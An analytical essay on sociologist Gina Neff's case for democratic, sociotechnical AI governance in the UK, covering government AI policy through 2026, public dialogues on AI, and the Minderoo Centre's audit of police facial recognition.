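# Gina Neff's case for democratic and sociotechnical AI governance in the UK

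## Gina Neff, her centre and the UK policy she addresses

Gina Neff is a sociologist of work and technology who argues that artificial intelligence in the UK should be accountable to the public. She wants binding rules, regulators who can enforce them, and a real say for the citizens, workers and civil society groups affected by AI systems. She also argues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an AI system, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it.

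### Career and posts

Neff took her doctorate in sociology at Columbia University and first studied people who worked in risky new industries. *Professor Gina Neff*, a profile from the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), lists three books. *Venture Labor* (2012) follows employees of New York's early internet companies through the dot-com boom and crash. Many of them accepted unstable jobs and company shares in place of secure wages, and Neff argued that firms had thereby moved economic risk onto individuals. *Self-Tracking* (2016), written with the anthropologist Dawn Nafus, is about people who record their own steps, sleep or moods, and the companies and doctors interested in those records. *Human-Centered Data Science* (2022), a textbook written with four co-authors, covers the human choices that shape a data analysis before anyone sees a result. None of the three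 is about AI regulation, but her policy work shares their concern with who makes decisions about a technology and who bears the consequences when those decisions go wrong.

Neff held a chair at the Oxford Internet Institute and Oxford's sociology department when Cambridge recruited her in September 2021 to lead the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, according to the centre's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021). *Prof Gina Neff*, her profile at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, lists her as still the centre's executive director in late 2026 and also as Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London. She is deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a £31 million consortium that funds research on trustworthy AI, according to its profile *Professor Gina Neff*, and she chaired its strategy group in 2024. UK Research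 and Innovation, the state's main research funder, funds the consortium, so Neff criticises government policy while helping to run a programme that the government pays for. She also sits on the boards of the Institute for the Future of Work, the Social Science Research Council and Reset.tech.

### What "sociotechnical" means

Calling AI sociotechnical means considering the technology together with the people, organisations, rules and power relations through which it has its effects. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed the idea of sociotechnical systems around 1950, after finding that new coal-cutting machinery had disappointed mine owners partly because it broke up the small teams miners had worked in.

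The harm an AI tool does can depend on how an organisation uses it. Suppose two employers buy the same software, which reads job applications and scores them. At the first, a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one consideration among several. The firm tells applicants about the software, and anyone it turns down can ask a person to look again. The second firm rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading further and tells them nothing. The software would be equally accurate in a laboratory test in both cases. Yet an applicant given a mistaken low score faces a delay at the first firm, but loses the job at the second and has no way to discover the mistake or appeal.

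The differences extend beyond the decision itself. Someone chose which past employees the software should treat as examples of success, and someone at each firm decided whether to check the results for bias against women or older applicants. A purely technical test can measure some consequences, such as unequal error rates between groups, but it cannot show whether a recruiter under time pressure ever overrules the score, or settle whether the firm should rank people by software at all. That last question is why Neff's interest in how systems work in practice leads to a political argument about who gets to decide.

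### The centre and the authorship of its documents

The Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy is named after the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian philanthropy that funded it. In the foreword to the centre's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), Neff wrote that the centre's purpose was "to shift the balance of power around digital technologies". She named work, trust and the environment as its founding themes, and promised to press for people affected by automated systems to "meaningfully participate in decisions about them". The centre then had a core team of ten, plus thirty affiliated researchers. Much of their output had little to do with AI, including reports on virtual reality, manipulative web design and the carbon footprint of British film and television.

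The centre also lobbies. During 2023 and early 2024, its staff sent evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and organised a letter from twenty academics and campaigners about researchers' access to social media data. In January 2024, Neff took part in a two-stage consultation that the technology secretary held with civil society groups on the government's AI plans.

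Neff's colleagues wrote several of the documents that people associate with her. Ann Kristin Glenster, the centre's senior policy adviser, wrote its 2023 submission on the government's AI white paper. Glenster and Sam Gilbert wrote the policy brief on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) published the same year, and Neff co-signed the foreword. Evani Radiya-Dixit wrote the centre's 2022 report on police use of facial recognition. Neff did co-write the research paper that grew out of that report, which she and Radiya-Dixit presented at an academic conference in 2023.

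The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, commissioned a model employment bill to protect workers from harmful uses of AI, and specialist lawyers drafted it. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy, Neff co-chaired the committee of legislators, academics, unions and campaign groups that advised them, and the centre's staff ran its secretariat. Her role is good evidence that she supports the bill's aim, but not that she agrees with every clause.

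### UK policy from the 2021 strategy to the 2023 white paper

The policy that Neff and her colleagues address began in September 2021, when Boris Johnson's Conservative government published a National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan for growth intended to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Its three aims were to invest in the foundations of the industry, spread the benefits across sectors and regions, and govern the technology effectively. Ministers promised a white paper on governance (a formal statement of policy that often precedes a bill) in early 2022.

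It came out a year late, in March 2023, under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. By then Rishi Sunak was prime minister and ChatGPT had been public for four months. The white paper described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity (the system learns patterns that nobody programmed in) and autonomy (it can act without a person directing each step), and left the exact boundary to regulators. It then set out five principles:

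- *Safety, security and robustness:* systems should work reliably, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks throughout a system's life.
- *Transparency and explainability:* people should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- *Fairness:* systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair outcomes in a market.
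- *Accountability and governance:* organisations should oversee their systems properly, with clear responsibility for each stage.
- *Contestability and redress:* people should have a way to dispute a harmful decision or outcome.

Existing regulators, rather than a new one, would each apply the principles in their own field: the Information Commissioner's Office to personal data, Ofcom to communications, the Financial Conduct Authority to banks and investment firms, and so on. In the hiring case, the Information Commissioner would look at how the employer handles applicants' data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission at whether the software discriminates. The policy was based on the idea that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so rules should apply to uses, which specialist regulators know best. That premise is close to a sociotechnical one, and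 the centre objected mostly to how little force the policy gave it.

The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers feared that new statutory duties would burden companies and quickly become outdated, so they asked regulators to apply the principles under their existing powers. When parliamentary time allowed, the government expected to add a duty to have due regard to the principles, which would require regulators to consider them but not to enforce them. A central team in government would watch for risks that crossed sectors and for gaps between regulators.

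### Bletchley, a change of government and the Action Plan

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, since one model can serve a bank, a school and a hospital. The government dealt with them separately. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Neff was at the AI Fringe during this period, a wider gathering of civil society, academia and industry, and gave interviews about the difficulties AI was already causing. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

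The government's formal response to the white paper consultation, in February 2024, kept the five principles and their non-statutory status. It gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. But ministers now accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need binding requirements, though they thought it too early to write them.

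Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month softened this to a plan to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. Even the manifesto promise covered only those few companies, so it would have done nothing directly for a job applicant rejected by an ordinary hiring tool.

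By January 2025 the emphasis had returned to growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the new government, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, agreed to take forward all fifty of its recommendations. The plan called for a twentyfold increase in the state's AI computing capacity by 2030, "AI growth zones" with faster planning permission for data centres, a National Data Library to open public data to researchers and companies, and a unit to support British AI firms. Public bodies were to look for promising tools, pilot them and spread those that worked. The plan presented regulation mainly as a condition of growth. It recommended more money for regulators' AI skills and a yearly report from every regulator on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation in its sector. Neff has criticised this order of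 priorities.

The promised bill was delayed repeatedly during 2025. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced private member's bills on AI regulation in November 2023 and March 2025, but such bills seldom pass without government support and neither became law. Parliament did pass the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which is relevant to the hiring example. It lets organisations make significant decisions about people by purely automated means in more situations than before, provided they inform the person and allow a challenge and a human review.

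### The position in December 2026

The UK has no AI act, and the government has neither introduced a dedicated AI bill nor set a timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2 December 2026). Andy Burnham, now prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that agreement on international principles should come first.

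Ministers have given more than one reason for waiting. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control, because it lacks the power and data centres to build one and because copyright law stands in the way. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". She also quoted John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the owners, but that does not amount to a ban.

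Narayan (2026) took a firmer tone on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" but emphasising expertise. Narayan noted that Parliament's early laws on child labour had achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors. Neff could use the same history to argue for capable regulators, adding that the 1833 inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce.

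The AI Security Institute is the inspectorate the government has chosen to build. In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that the institute had more than a hundred technical staff and that ministers had been working with the AI companies and the US government to keep its access to powerful models before release. No AI statute guarantees this access, so it depends on agreement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, along with £10 million a year to study how AI will affect jobs.

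Some new AI law is coming through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen. Detailed regulations and a consultation are to follow. Burnham conceded that the bill does not address the wider problems of AI.

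Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" for G20 members to agree to. The compact would seek human control over AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Prime Minister Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Neff would want more, because her idea of democratic accountability also gives workers and citizens a part in decisions between elections.

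The UK still follows its 2023 design for AI regulation, although the government that drew it up has left office. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with obligations proportionate to risk and stronger independent oversight. In its reply on 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool must therefore still rely on data protection and equality law, and must first find out that the employer used the tool.

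## Democratic accountability and the public's say over AI

Neff makes her fullest case for public control over AI in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025), an essay that began as a talk at Columbia University in November 2024, in the week of Donald Trump's re-election. She and her colleagues had once assumed that digital technology would have a liberating effect on politics. She now argues that AI is concentrating power instead, and that democratic societies may not be able to withstand the result.

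### Democracy at work and the politics of technology

Neff uses "democracy" to mean that "decision-making should be accountable and transparent to the public" and that people should participate broadly in the decisions that affect their lives, including decisions at work. The second part comes from the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who argued in 1993 for democratically run firms. They pointed out that liberal theorists usually expect a government to answer to the people it governs, yet accept that owners may run a company as they see fit, provided markets are competitive enough.

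The wider definition matters for AI because companies make so many of the decisions about where to use it. In the hiring software example, Neff's view implies that the firm's recruiters should help choose the software and that applicants should know it exists. A narrow view of democracy would require only that the firm obey a fair employment law passed by Parliament. Neff does not say how much weight each group's views should have, or who would settle a dispute between staff who want a tool and applicants who do not.

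Her other starting point is Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", in which Winner called technologies "ways of building order in our world". His best-known example is a set of bridges on Long Island that the planner Robert Moses supposedly built low to keep Black New Yorkers, who often travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach. Neff concedes that historians largely discount this account of his motives. Winner's general claim can still hold, because low bridges block buses whatever the builder intended.

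Winner, however, argued that some technologies have political effects because of how people designed or arranged them, so a different design would have had different effects. He also made the stronger claim that other technologies more or less require a particular kind of authority. For example, a state with nuclear weapons needs a strict chain of command to control them. Neff does not say which claim fits AI, and much of her argument depends on the answer.

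### Her four premises

Neff's first premise is that AI centralises control. She begins with a 2017 lecture in which the researcher Kate Crawford argued that AI and fascist movements both tend to centralise power and track populations. Crawford's example was a European supercomputer called Mare Nostrum ("our sea"), a phrase Italian Fascists had used for the Mediterranean. The name is weak evidence about the technology, and Neff's example of Amazon is stronger. Amazon began by selling books and went on to rent computing to other companies, and AI developers now depend on it. Neff writes that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity.

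She gives no source for that number, and it was out of date. It matches Fierce Network's figures for the third quarter of 2022, when Amazon took 34% of spending on cloud infrastructure and Microsoft took 21%. Those are shares of spending, not capacity. The two companies' combined share had fallen to 49% by the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and to 45% a year later, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). But Google grew over the same period, and the three companies together still take 61%, the same share as in 2023. Her premise therefore still holds if it refers to three firms instead of two.

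Downloadable models are a bigger difficulty for this argument. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these models are now close behind the best closed ones. A council or trade union can run one on its own machines, adapt it, and keep it even if the developer changes its terms. This makes the organisation less dependent on any single AI company. It does less to reduce dependence on the owners of computing hardware, because serving a large model to many people takes expensive hardware that most organisations rent, and training a rival model takes far more.

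Open models don't help the people AI is used on, either. An employer that screens applicants with a downloaded model has as much power over them as one that buys the service from Microsoft, and may be harder for a regulator to spot. Neff treats two complaints as one here, that a few companies own the infrastructure and that organisations use AI to control people. Open models address part of the first, and publicly owned computing would address more of it. In response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers promised researchers and small companies access to supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, but Neff thinks the private cloud drives AI and government machines do not.

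The second premise is that stories about AI feed an ideology of growth. Neff calls it "futuring work" when leaders describe a technology's future in ways that steer how people adopt it. She writes that AI could be about play, creativity or democracy, but that British politicians have settled on growth and sprinkled it "like fairy dust" over the country's economic problems. She is right about the tone. Matt Clifford wrote in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for its five missions, especially growth. But the plan came out the day before Neff submitted her essay, and she criticises the rhetoric around it without examining any of its recommendations.

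Neff's most striking figure comes from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who by her account said that currently available AI could raise productivity growth to 5% a year for five years. Productivity added about 2.4 percentage points a year to the UK's potential growth before the financial crisis and has added only 0.4 since, according to the Bank of England's *Can AI make Cutlery*, so 5% would be far above either rate. The figure may be a tenfold error. Earlier in 2024, as shadow minister, Kyle had spoken of 0.5% productivity growth from "currently available digital technology", according to Computer Weekly's *Labour will use AI to grow the economy by 0.5%*. Neff cites a transcript from October, and Kyle could have raised his claim by then, but the wording is so similar that someone may have dropped a decimal point. Adding half a percentage point would still more than double the recent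 rate, so even the smaller figure supports her complaint that ministers expected a great deal from AI.

Neff does not oppose growth, and she blames the Conservatives for the lack of it, but she asks who benefits from it and where. Poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, clean and label the data that AI systems learn from, while the profits go elsewhere. She compares today's enthusiasm for AI with the American bet on technology in the 1990s, which she thinks enriched elites and crowded out other people's futures. In *AI’s existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), writing from Oxford, make the related argument that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more in return than promises of growth.

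*Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, argues that delay is also risky, because governments that fail to seize AI risk falling behind on productivity and on the capacity to run public services, and those losses compound. People who rely on public services would be hurt most, and Neff does not estimate how much slower adoption would harm them. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who later co-signed a policy brief with Neff, suggested a way to combine the two concerns. In a podcast listed as the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Why is AI-driven productivity a decade away in the UK* (2024), she argued that public services should drive the take-up of AI.

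Third, Neff argues that promoters of AI put efficiency above accountability. She draws her evidence from the US, quoting the policy writers Ami Fields-Meyer and Janet Haven, who argued that people cannot easily get redress when AI systems harm them at work, in court or in hospital. She adds that President Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and his 2023 executive order created no binding rules to make AI tools accountable to the public. That last claim is slightly too sweeping, because the order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government until Trump revoked it two days before her essay appeared.

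A British example would have better shown that people cannot contest a system they have never heard of. In the speech about 0.5% growth, Kyle complained that the government's public register of its algorithms had gained one report so far that year and none in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that a Cabinet Office team was meanwhile running ten AI pilots, including one on pharmacy fraud and another on moving asylum seekers out of hotels.

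The fourth premise, that AI combines absolute control with unaccountable power, overlaps with the first and has the weakest support. Neff points to the data centres, power supplies and undersea cables that companies plan largely out of public view, and to the Bletchley summit, where she thinks companies posed as the only true experts. She also notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have admitted that large language models are setting back progress towards their carbon targets. But the public knows this because the companies publish environmental reports, which Neff counts among the few existing ways to hold them accountable. "Absolute" is also too strong for Britain, where a data centre needs planning permission and residents can object. The Action Plan's growth zones, which speed up planning decisions, could weaken that check.

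### Undemocratic by nature, or as now built?

Neff's wording is inconsistent on whether AI is inherently undemocratic or only undemocratic in its current form. In the essay's abstract, she refers to AI's "inherent tendencies toward centralization and control", but she limits the four premises to "today's instantiation of AI technologies". In the conclusion, she says that alternatives exist and that the results will be undemocratic if society leaves the decisions to "the titans of tech". The same inconsistency appears within two sentences of her April 2025 opinion piece, *Whether democracy can survive AI will depend on us*. She writes that AI "can be seen as inherently anti-democratic" in some ways, and then describes its faults "as it exists now". She adds that AI could strengthen elections, support artists and help frontline public workers.

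Neff's remedy only makes sense on the weaker reading, in which AI's politics come from the people who own and build it, so different owners, rules and designs could change them. If AI resembled Winner's nuclear weapons, nobody could redesign it to suit a democracy, and the sensible policy would be to use as little of it as possible. Most of what she writes fits the weaker reading.

Neff still has to show that a more democratic kind of AI can compete with the commercial kind. The essay contains no working example. The opinion piece mentions people who adapt AI tools to share out council resources more fairly, and campaigns against facial recognition and biased hiring algorithms, but names none of them. Her reasons for hope are also general. She says that workers resist and modify the tools they receive, and that the climate crisis may force companies to account for their energy use. Her third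 reason, that people must rebuild trust in each other and in institutions, is a condition for success rather than a reason to expect it.

### What an election leaves undecided

Labour won the 2024 election promising growth, so ministers can fairly claim democratic authority for a growth-led AI policy. Neff's definition helps to show that the public still lacks a say over particular uses of AI. Voters choose one party on tax, health, immigration and everything else at once, so an election can't settle whether they think the police should scan faces in the street or a bank should let software refuse loans. Companies that nobody elected also make many of these choices.

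Labour's promises on AI went beyond growth. Before the election, Kyle said that a Labour government would be open about its own use of AI and would require developers of frontier AI to produce safety reports, according to Computer Weekly. Ministers had a growth plan ready within seven months, but more than two years on, no AI statute requires the reports. A citizen who voted for both growth and safety reports can object on democratic grounds without opposing growth.

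A good objection to Neff's case is that voters can dismiss a minister but not a campaign group or a panel of volunteers. A workforce with a veto might also block a tool that patients or passengers badly want. Neff does not propose to replace Parliament, so public participation would have to either inform elected government or constrain it. She has written little about which she wants.

### The dialogues in Liverpool and Cambridge

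The best British example of the participation she favours is a pair of public dialogues held in September 2024. In a public dialogue, members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it with specialists and report their views to policymakers. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public commissioned the two dialogues. The research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran them and wrote the report. Neff did not write the report or its foreword, but three months later she put her name to a brief that relied on it.

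Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer (2024) report in *AI and the Missions for Government* that 40 people took part, 21 in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. Each received £180 for a day's work. They watched short videos about AI beforehand, then discussed its use in health, education, policing or energy in groups of seven or eight, with at least one AI specialist at each table. After lunch they changed topic, and in the last hour they considered what rules AI in public services would need.

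Many of them were keen on efficiency and wanted AI to take paperwork away from nurses, teachers and police officers, speed up court cases and cut energy bills. They wanted it as a "co-pilot" for human experts and opposed leaving a diagnosis to it alone. They also worried about biased surveillance, children's screen time and services that would shut out people who do not use digital tools. One Liverpool participant, thinking about self-driving vehicles, said "it would be nice if the trains just worked, or the buses."

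The participants' views on governance came close to Neff's. Every group had low trust in both the government and the technology industry. Participants asked for independent regulators in each sector that would include citizens and have the power to enforce restrictions. They wanted public services to keep any savings from AI and never to let companies profit from personal data. A Cambridge participant called fear of robots a distraction from "the big companies having all the power".

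Forty people are too few to represent the country. Harris and colleagues describe both groups as broadly reflecting the UK population, but their own breakdown shows that Liverpool had nobody aged 65 or over and Cambridge had recruited only two. Almost a fifth of the population is that old, and the exclusion of people who avoid digital services was one of the main worries. The organisers also drew the starting list of issues from Labour's manifesto and policy papers, and asked how AI could serve the government's missions. Many participants had raised job losses unprompted at the start of the day, but the focus on public services then moved the discussion away from them. That is a serious omission for someone whose idea of democracy includes the workplace.

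### Citizens' assemblies and the link to decisions

Neff co-signed the foreword to ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK’s strategic approach to AI* (2024) with Coyle, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence and Jessica Montgomery, ai@cam's director. The Minderoo Centre and the Bennett Institute published the brief jointly with ai@cam. It discusses the Liverpool and Cambridge findings alongside almost a decade of earlier dialogues. People kept asking who benefits from AI and seldom saw innovation and regulation as opposites, but AI policy repeatedly failed to deliver what they asked for.

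The brief gives three reasons. Dialogues are expensive and take a lot of staff time. Research and development runs on a different timetable from public deliberation, so the public's views can arrive after developers have settled the design. Organisers also struggle to turn what people say into action, because no lasting mechanism connects the discussions to research or policy. ai@cam suggests longer-term citizens' assemblies as a possible answer. Organisers usually choose the members by lot to resemble the wider population, and the members hear evidence over several meetings before making recommendations.

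An assembly could help with continuity, but it would cost more. Participants in the 2024 dialogues were paid £7,200 in total. At the same rate, paying a hundred people to meet for six days would cost £108,000, excluding the venue and facilitators. An assembly would probably also take longer, and a new AI model can change the question between meetings. The think tank Demos is spending €1 million on Waves, a trial with two councils that uses AI and other software to try to make deliberation quicker and cheaper, according to The MJ, a local government magazine.

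Even an affordable assembly may have no power. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) rank public processes by how much authority they transfer. At the first level above no authority, a decision-maker chooses the question, hears the public's conclusions and may ignore them. At the next, the decision-maker must carry out the conclusions unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. Above that, the conclusions are binding. The 2024 dialogues reached the first level at most, because a university had commissioned them and no minister had agreed to respond. But Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an institution to the results of a poor process, and one day's discussion among forty people would be a weak basis for law.

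Ireland has linked public deliberation more firmly to government decisions. Its parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016 with abortion on the agenda, and resolved in advance that the government would respond to each recommendation. A parliamentary committee then examined the assembly's proposals, and voters changed the constitution in a 2018 referendum. British exercises on AI have had no comparable promise. In January 2026 the UK government published a study of AI skills that included public dialogue. The work had ended ten months earlier, and the study was published with a statement that its findings were not government policy.

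Organisations that Neff helps to run have funded work on public participation in AI. Besides her post at Responsible AI UK, she is associate director of the Digital Good Network, according to the Bennett School, and the network also supported her essay. Both bodies backed Public Voices in AI, an £850,000 project led by Helen Kennedy, according to the University of Sheffield's *New UKRI project*. The six members of the public who advised the project wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that less than a quarter of the population feel that decisions about AI represent their views and values. Responsible AI UK also funds a project led by Simone Stumpf at Glasgow to help people without technical training audit AI systems for harm, according to its *PHAWM*. Both projects fit Neff's argument, but she leads neither, and there is no clear evidence that either has changed national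 policy.

The clearest effect so far is in local government in Cambridgeshire, where almost 100 residents took part in a dialogue on AI between November 2025 and May 2026, according to ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026). They first drew up principles, then returned months later to question the teams behind six projects on problems such as planning, housing, fly-tipping and social care. ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026) explains that residents had also helped set the criteria for selecting projects. The dialogue dealt with two of the barriers in the 2024 brief, because people spoke before the design was final and came back to see what had happened. However, the account comes from the organisers, who do not mention Neff, and the decisions were made by a university programme, which is much easier to influence than the Treasury.

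## Judging AI in use: the audit of police facial recognition

The Cambridgeshire residents could question the teams behind six AI projects because the organisers had invited them, but most people affected by an AI system are never invited. In October 2022 the centre published a method for examining a system from outside, a sociotechnical audit of police facial recognition in England and Wales. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow supervised by Neff, developed the audit and wrote the report, *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022).

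### Testing the software and judging its use

To use live facial recognition, police point a camera at a street or crowd. Software compares each passing face with a watchlist of images of people the police want to find. If the similarity between two faces passes a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

A model test measures how well the software makes the comparison. The National Physical Laboratory (2026), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Corsight software that Essex Police uses. The software picked out 89% of the people it should have found, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It wrongly flagged one face in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800.

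If 57,000 people walk past the camera in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist, the software would find about nine of the ten. With the long list it would also flag about ten people who were not on it, so more than half the alerts would be wrong, while with the short list it would wrongly flag about one. The difference comes from how many people the police decide to look for, since the software is the same in both cases.

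A sociotechnical audit also covers that decision, along with where the police put the camera, what officers do with an alert and what happens to someone they stop by mistake. Researchers use the term differently. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, study how an algorithm and its users affect each other, with targeted advertising as their case. Radiya-Dixit focuses more on the law and the institution that runs the system.

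### How Radiya-Dixit built the audit

Radiya-Dixit, a computer scientist by training, spent a year on the project. At the launch, recorded in the centre's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), she explained that she had collected standards from legislation, court judgments, the Information Commissioner's recommendations and existing research. More than thirty people and organisations from universities, government, civil society and policing gave her feedback. She then turned the standards into a scorecard of questions in four sections: legal compliance, technical reliability, human decision-making, and expertise and oversight.

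Police forces already had impact assessments to fill in, but these were often broad and many dealt only with the law. Radiya-Dixit designed the scorecard for regulators, campaigners and others independent of the police, because she thought their scrutiny would be more impartial. She tried it on the live trials by South Wales Police (2017 to 2019) and the Metropolitan Police (2016 to 2019), and on a South Wales trial of a mobile phone app between December 2021 and March 2022.

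### The South Wales live trial, section by section

Under human rights law, an intrusion on privacy must have a clear legal basis and be necessary in a democratic society. South Wales Police's watchlist included people the force had arrested but who had not been convicted. The force had also used the cameras at a peaceful protest. Radiya-Dixit concluded that the trial might have failed both requirements.

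Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had already challenged the trial in court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds. The judges held that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The judgment therefore supports most of the audit's legal findings, but gives less support to the doubt about necessity.

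The questions on technical reliability cover accuracy, fairness between groups and how carefully police use the software. By the force's own figures, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff were wrong. The force blamed poor-quality images. The audit's main criticism was that nobody had openly evaluated the system for bias, or checked whether officers used it in a discriminatory way.

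When asked about accuracy, police forces usually point out that an officer checks every alert. The third section therefore covers how officers review alerts, how the force trains them and who is accountable for mistakes. The centre found that none of the three deployments had ensured a reliable human check or given people a clear remedy for harm, according to its press release *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022).

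The best figures on how well officers check alerts come from London, where Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the Met's trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The software produced 42 alerts, and officers dismissed 16 of them as false. They managed to stop 22 of the remaining 26 people, but 14 of those 22 were the wrong person.

South Wales Police had an ethics body, but its available meeting notes showed no independent experts in human rights or data protection, according to the report as quoted in Biometric Update's *'Minimum ethical and legal standards' urged for UK facial recognition*. The force also had not consulted the public or civil society before it began. Better software would have reduced the false alerts in Cardiff but would not have changed the watchlist or the ethics body.

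### Three failures and a call for a ban

The other two deployments also failed. ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* reported that the Met had not recorded the ethnicity or sex of the people it stopped and arrested because of the cameras, and had not disclosed its internal evaluation of bias. According to Greenberg's *UK Police Use of Facial Recognition Found to be 'Unethical'*, the audit also found that a court would probably have ruled the Met's trial unlawful.

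South Wales Police had improved its practice by the time it trialled the phone app, which officers used to identify people they had already stopped. But the watchlist still included images of people never convicted, which the force had no right to keep, and the force set no clear limit on how minor an offence could put someone on the list. The force considered the trial a success. Sixty officers used the app 42 times on 35 people and identified a missing 15-year-old who would not give his name, according to Biometric Update's *South Wales Police claim success with facial recognition app trial*.

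Radiya-Dixit's report supported calls for a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces, because existing law did not protect people well enough and all three deployments had fallen short. Neff backed this, telling Tech Monitor that her advice to the police was "Don't do it" and that nobody had shown the deployments to be effective or safe.

The audit alone does not justify a ban, since the failures it found could equally be a reason to write a law, shorten the watchlists and appoint better ethics committees. Tony Porter, a former Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had argued against a suspension a few months earlier. Jacques (2022), in *'Unethical' not to use LFR as a force for good*, quotes him as saying it is unethical to use the technology badly but also unethical not to use it when it can save lives.

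Much of this disagreement is about how well the technology works. The Met told Tech Monitor that the cameras had led to arrests for grievous bodily harm, drug dealing and escape from prison. But a list of arrests does not show how many of the people officers would have caught without the cameras, so Neff could fairly say the Met had not proved its case, though she had not shown that the benefit was small.

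The police also objected to how the researchers had worked. A Met spokesperson said the force would have welcomed a chance to show them its latest data and legal framework, and that the courts had recognised a firm legal basis for using facial recognition. South Wales Police said the Bridges case had helped it use the technology responsibly and fairly.

### The weaknesses of the method

Radiya-Dixit and the people she consulted chose the standards, only some of which are law. The scorecard also covers, for example, whether a force publishes its documents in immigrants' languages. Neff defended going beyond the law, citing safeguards when a public body buys technology, which a court case might never consider. That is reasonable, but when the headline verdict is that a force failed "minimum ethical and legal standards", readers cannot tell which failures were illegal and which were poor practice.

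It is also unclear whether any use of facial recognition could pass the audit. When someone at the launch asked for an example, Radiya-Dixit said there was potential for one but could not name it. Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, replied that some use had to be able to pass, or the audit would be a list of unattainable ideals. Nour Haider of the campaign group Privacy International thought a pass was highly unlikely, and saw that as a reason to restrict the technology to narrow uses such as checking one person's identity inside a police station. All three of the uses audited failed, including a trial that a court had already ruled unlawful, so the results cannot show whether the scorecard distinguishes good policing from bad.

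Outsiders also have to rely on what the police publish. The Met did not disclose its evaluation, which might have shown serious bias or none at all. Radiya-Dixit could fairly mark the force down for secrecy, but that secrecy is not evidence of discrimination.

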